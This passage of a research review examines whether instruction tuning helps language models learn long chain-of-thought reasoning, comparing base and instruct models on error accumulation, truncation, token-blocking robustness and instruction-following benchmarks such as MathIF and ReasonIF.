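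A model can also check its work without writing "wait". Zeng and colleagues reported that Mistral-Small-24B came to check a result or backtrack in about half of its responses after zero RL, but Kou and colleagues found almost no use of "wait" in the same model. Either the model uses other words when it checks its work, or the AI model that Zeng and colleagues used to label its responses overcounted these behaviors. The second explanation is plausible because when Kou and colleagues compared two AI judges with human experts on 60 sentences, one judge's labels showed a fall in revisions where the experts found a rise.

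Still, the visible style of long, self-correcting reasoning seems to come mostly from training data. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is also consistent with this, since its base model wrote "wait" before reinforcement learning.

### A check outside mathematics

In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on a different task, judging from supplied evidence whether a news claim is real, fake or ambiguous. A response had to give one of these labels in double square brackets, within 128 tokens. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 5.1% across the benchmark's accuracy measures, against 50.0% for the instruct version. Xu and colleagues attribute the base model's low score mainly to its failure to produce the label in the required form.

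Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 61.1%, close to the 63.6% of the post-trained Qwen3-8B. But the paper reports exactly the same scores elsewhere for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, so one of the labels must be wrong, and the 61.1% may not belong to Qwen3-8B-Base. The contrast with Llama doesn't depend on that figure, because a second Qwen base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, averaged 53.9%. Its post-trained version averaged only 1.3%, probably because the prompt didn't suit its template.

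Xu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data contains richer reasoning patterns. Exposure to question-answer text would explain the result at least as well, because the task requires only a short label in a fixed form, without long reasoning.

### What best predicts success

Reasoning-rich pretraining predicts the success of later reasoning training better than instruction tuning or simple exposure to question-answer text does. Bansal and colleagues found that adding mathematics to pretraining made reinforcement learning work better when general instruction data was already present. Akter and colleagues compared two sets of question-answer data in equal proportions and got much better results with the more varied set.

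Exposure to question-answer text predicts whether a base model will answer at all when it first sees a prompt. Such exposure can matter a lot for zero RL, but a suitable prompt can provide much of the same benefit, as it did for DeepSeek-V3-Base.

The two kinds of exposure are hard to separate completely because most reasoning data consists of problems with solutions. A cleaner experiment would pretrain one model on questions paired with solutions and another on the same mathematics rewritten as continuous explanation. Neither model would train on any other instruction data, and both would then get the same reinforcement learning. The nearest existing comparison, on Llama-3.2-3B, added question-answer text to the web text, so it can't isolate the effect of the question-answer format.

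Researchers who don't know what a base model trained on can still measure what it can do. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k after it. They included worked examples in the prompt when measuring the earlier score, which reduces the risk of mistaking unfamiliarity with the format for a lack of ability.

The reply to zero RL is therefore partly right. Many base models have trained on requests and responses, and nobody has shown that zero RL would succeed on a large language model that had seen none. But if ordinary pretraining data can supply enough of these examples, a model does not need separate instruction tuning before it learns to reason.

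## How long chains of thought fail, and whether instruction following prevents it

The claim that instruction tuning must come first assumes that a model trained to do what a user asks will keep working on the problem for thousands of tokens, whereas a base model will drift away from it and reach the answer only by luck. Whether this is right depends on the ways long responses fail. Some never give an answer and others give a wrong one, but an accuracy score counts both as failures.

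### Unfinished answers and wrong answers

A response earns credit only if the grading program finds an answer in it and that answer is correct. Single-try accuracy is therefore a product:

pass@1 = P(readable answer) × P(correct, given a readable answer)

Truncation alone can halve a model's score. Suppose one model gives a readable answer to all 100 problems in a test and gets 60 right, while another runs out of tokens before answering 50 of them and gets 30 of the other 50 right. Both models are right 60% of the time when they answer, but the first scores 60% and the second scores 30%.

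Real results are rarely this clear-cut, because hard problems tend to produce long responses. If only 10 of the 50 unfinished responses would have reached the right answer, a higher limit would raise the second model's score to 40%, not 60%. Responses that reach the limit also differ in whether they contain an answer. The model that Wang and colleagues trained from a base checkpoint often reached the limit without a solution, whereas Llama-3.2-3B boxed an answer early and then repeated itself.

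Researchers could separate the two kinds of failure by logging a few more figures:

- the share of responses that reach the limit, and how many of those already contain an answer
- the share that end normally but without a readable answer
- the accuracy of readable answers on problems that both models answered
- the share of truncated responses that end in repeated text
- the score on the same problems with the limit doubled

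If doubling the limit raises the score, the model needed more room. If the truncated responses end in loops, more room won't help.

Few studies report these figures, but Zhang and colleagues found that about 12% of Qwen3 base models' responses on AIME had no final answer. If those responses had been as accurate as the rest, a score of 10.0% would have risen only to about 11.4%. Most failures in that test were wrong answers, which better stopping could not have fixed.

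### How errors accumulate

Instruction tuning might also make wrong answers less common, by making each step of the reasoning a little more dependable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the usual model of how errors build up. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes t steps with probability p^t:

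| Steps | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can complete with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 steps when p is 99.9%.

This arithmetic makes the proposed mechanism more plausible than it first sounds. If instruction tuning prevented nine out of ten small slips, a model that usually failed at 100-step problems would usually solve them, even if it learned no new mathematics. But anything else that prevents the slips, including reinforcement learning or a lower sampling temperature, would have the same effect.

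Sinha and colleagues tested the model's assumption that p stays constant with a very simple task. They gave each language model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest language models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Format errors were not the main cause.

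Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors they put in, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models handled a long history well if it was correct, but errors in it still lowered their accuracy. This happened even with the instruct version of Qwen3-235B, so instruction tuning does not stop one mistake from leading to others.

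Qwen3 models in thinking mode were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning traces did not refer to the earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less inclined to continue patterns in their context, or that removing the old traces from the history may have helped. Deleting the history also helped models without a thinking mode, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

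### What checking and backtracking change

The simple model also assumes that mistakes are never repaired. But a language model can check its work during a long chain of thought and repair the mistakes it finds. If it makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and repairs 90% of those mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of completing 100 steps without one rises from 37% to 90%.

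But checking adds steps, which can also go wrong. If the model repairs only half of its mistakes and checking doubles the chain to 200 steps, its chance of success is 0.995^200, or 37%, which is no better than without checking. This may be what happens early in reasoning SFT, when models have learned the length and phrasing of self-correction but not how to correct their mistakes.

Models can leave most of their own errors uncorrected. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks for language models, cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5, which was right 66% of the time, corrected 26.8% of its errors. The strongest of the three models tested was right 94% of the time but corrected only 16.7% of its errors, perhaps because its few mistakes were harder to spot. GPT-3.5 predates training on long chains of thought, so newer models may do much better.

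Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured recovery by planting mistakes. They took problems that a model had solved, altered one step of the solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. These are the shares of planted mistakes that led to a wrong final answer (BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks):

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
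|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

On grade-school problems, Gemma nearly always recovered, usually by continuing with the correct numbers as if the mistake weren't there. When Jia and Mu changed a number in a harder arithmetic task, Gemma got 64.5% of the answers wrong. The 40.9% failure rate for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because human annotators found a rate of 24% in a small random sample where the automatic labels gave 44%. The annotators still found more failures on BIG-Bench Hard than on the easier tests.

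Gemma and Llama are both instruct models, but mistakes still spread through their reasoning on problems that were hard for them. The distilled DeepSeek model, which learned from reasoning traces without general instruction tuning first, did much better. For this model, however, Jia and Mu inserted mistakes into the solution it writes after thinking, so it may have reused an answer it had already worked out.

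### Blocking a model's preferred words

The strongest evidence that instruction tuning helps a model stay on course comes from *Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026). Whenever a model is about to start a new word, their software blocks the most likely token and makes the model use the next most likely one. The model can then finish the word freely. A model with a flexible grasp of the problem should find another way to say the same thing.

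They tested base and instruct models on GSM8K with the same two worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the share of problems solved under normal conditions that the model still solved with words blocked:

| Model | Base, first choice blocked | Instruct, first choice blocked | Instruct, top eight blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% | 51% |
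| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% | about 5% |

With the top eight choices blocked, every base model in the table fell below 8%. The gap between base and instruct models was small for factual questions, which need no chain of reasoning. The gap also depended on model size. At half a billion parameters, the instruct version of Qwen2.5 kept only 6% of its correct answers, no more than the base version. At 32 billion, the instruct version kept 93% and the base version 59%. At 70 billion parameters, Llama's instruct model kept about 75% of its accuracy and its base model 36%.

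In the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma pairs, the instruct model recovered more often than the base model, even from a larger disturbance. It was more confident in its first choice, so it gave the replacement a lower probability than the base model gave its own replacement. A milder disturbance therefore can't explain the instruct models' advantage.

This fits the proposed mechanism, but only for short reasoning, because Kamijo and colleagues used grade-school problems and a limit of 512 tokens. They also blocked the preferred choice at nearly every word, which disturbs the reasoning far more than ordinary sampling does. They compared released models, so other post-training could have produced the advantage. They say differences in post-training are the likely reason Llama behaved differently.

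Kamijo and colleagues looked closely at 64 problems that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved normally but failed when its first choices were blocked. In most of these failures, the model didn't finish its answer. It either never wrote an answer line or repeated a fragment until it ran out of tokens. It gave a confident wrong answer less often. Doubling the token limit made no real difference. An instruct model can therefore lose track of its reasoning and fail to stop, which instruction tuning should prevent. The paper has no similar breakdown for the base models, so we can't tell whether their extra failures were mostly loops or mistakes.

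A base model that is easily thrown off course can still learn to reason, as the Llama-3.1-8B base model did from gpt-oss traces.

### Accuracy without the expected format

Jia and Mu had hoped to plant mistakes in the base version of Gemma-2-9B as well. They couldn't make a fair comparison because it almost never wrote numbered steps for them to alter. Their preliminary test used 50 questions from each source:

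| Test | Instruct accuracy | Base accuracy, no examples | Base accuracy, three examples | Base responses with at least three steps, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 50% | 76% | 0% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 16% | 70% | 0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 8% | 36% | 22% |

Without examples, the base model scored below chance on MMLU, a four-way multiple-choice test, so many of its answers must have been unreadable. Three worked examples closed nearly all of the gap on MMLU, about 70% on GSM8K, and just over half on BIG-Bench Hard. The remaining 22-point gap on BIG-Bench Hard is too large for the small sample to explain.

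So the base model could solve many of the problems and mostly needed to be shown what kind of response to give. It didn't need the numbered steps, since it got 76% of the GSM8K problems right without them. Instruction tuning is a good way to get numbered steps, but correct answers don't seem to depend on them, at least on problems this short.

### Better reasoning with worse obedience

If following instructions makes reasoning reliable, the two abilities should improve together. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems ranging from grade-school level to AIME. Each problem comes with one to three instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas, answering in Chinese or ending with a set phrase. A response passes only if it follows every instruction, whether or not the mathematics is right.

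None of the 23 reasoning models did well. The best, Qwen3-14B, passed 50.7% of the time. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, a zero-RL model, passed only 15.5% of the time but solved 67.6% of the problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct passed 9.0% and solved 37.1%, so a model labeled "Instruct" may still follow instructions poorly.

The training runs in the same study are more informative, because they follow the same models before and after. Fu and colleagues started from four Qwen2.5 base models. They used 18,000 reasoning traces from QwQ-32B for supervised training and about 40,000 problems for reinforcement learning. In each cell, the first number is the share of MathIF responses that met every demand and the second is average accuracy on mathematics tests:

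| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 / 1.2 | 16.0 / 13.6 | 9.3 / 18.9 | 9.8 / 20.7 |
| Reasoning SFT | 7.9 / 4.2 | 7.9 / 23.1 | 7.9 / 14.4 | 8.1 / 29.1 |
| Reasoning SFT, then RL | 7.9 / 12.5 | 7.6 / 32.8 | 7.1 / 24.7 | 8.6 / 40.7 |
| Zero RL | 9.5 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 28.4 | 8.3 / 24.9 | 7.9 / 32.6 |
| Zero RL with a format reward | 11.0 / 11.2 | 14.5 / 24.8 | 7.6 / 24.0 | 7.9 / 32.7 |

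Math scores rose in 15 of the 16 runs, and instruction following got worse in 15. The exceptions were reasoning SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which lowered its math score, and the format reward on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which slightly improved its instruction following.

Most of the drops in instruction following are too small to distinguish from noise, since a score near 10% on 420 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The models also followed instructions so rarely at the start that they had little room to get worse. In the clearest case, the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model followed instructions half as often after SFT and reinforcement learning as before, but scored more than twice as high in mathematics. These runs are therefore weak evidence that reasoning training damages instruction following, but they support Ren and colleagues' finding with IFEval that better reasoning doesn't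 depend on better instruction following.

Length seems to be part of the problem, apparently because models lose track of an instruction when many tokens of reasoning separate it from the answer. Fu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model further with reinforcement learning under different token limits. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, it followed the instructions 19.1% of the time and averaged 28.7% in mathematics. With a limit of 8,000, it followed them 14.3% of the time and averaged 39.8%. When they repeated the instructions at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, Qwen3-32B followed them 59.3% of the time instead of 43.8%, but it solved 63.8% of the problems instead of 70.0%.

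*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect outside mathematics. Li and colleagues tested models on IFEval with and without a prompt to reason step by step before answering. Reasoning lowered the scores of 13 out of 14 models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%. After reading the responses, they found that reasoning often helped with precise formatting, but did harm when a model focused on the content and forgot a simple rule, or added a helpful comment that broke one.

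The study didn't measure how well the models reasoned, so it can't show whether following instructions helps reasoning. In its tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 63.6% on IFEval and the distilled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 30.9%. But in separate results, the distilled model did better on AIME 2024, scoring more than 50% while the instruct model scored about 12%.

Those tests mostly judge the response a user sees. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies instructions to the reasoning trace itself, which is closer to the proposed mechanism. Each of its 300 questions in mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning comes with an instruction on how to reason, for example in a certain language, within a word limit or entirely in capitals. Six open reasoning models obeyed only 15.6% of the time in their reasoning, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the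 main response. None ever reasoned in capitals or in JSON, a structured data format, when told to.

The models followed instructions least on the question sets they found hardest, but difficulty could easily lower both instruction following and accuracy, so this pattern doesn't show that one helps the other. Training gives a better test. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples of reasoning that followed instructions. Instruction following in its reasoning rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. More of the same training raised instruction following to 44% and lowered accuracy to 68%. The second drop in accuracy may come from overfitting, as Kwon and colleagues believe, but there is no sign that following instructions more closely makes a chain of thought more accurate.

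### Which habits make reasoning more reliable

A model can ignore a user's extra demands and still stay on task. For example, it might use commas after being asked to avoid them, yet work on the right problem, reach an answer and stop. The MathIF and ReasonIF results are evidence against the idea that following instructions in general makes reasoning reliable, but they don't rule out a benefit from narrower habits, such as staying on the problem and stopping after reaching an answer.

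The evidence is strongest for the habit of giving a readable answer and then stopping. Examples in the prompt improved the Gemma base model's scores largely by showing it how to answer, and Ring-Zero's stricter format rule taught a base model to end its response. Neither fix involved instruction tuning, so the habit matters more than how the model acquires it. But once a model gives a readable answer nearly every time, better stopping can hardly raise its score.

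Models can also stop too early. When Jia and Mu inserted a sentence asserting a wrong answer into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's solutions to grade-school problems, 97.7% of its continuations were empty. The model seems to have treated the inserted sentence as its final answer.

There is weaker evidence that the ability to recover after an unlikely word is a cause. This ability could reduce wrong answers as well as unfinished ones, and instruct models were clearly better at recovering in three of the four families at 7 to 12 billion parameters. But nobody has shown that instruction tuning alone produces this ability, or that it lasts for thousands of tokens. Kamijo and colleagues' test would be far more informative if it were run on AIME problems with matched copies of one base model.
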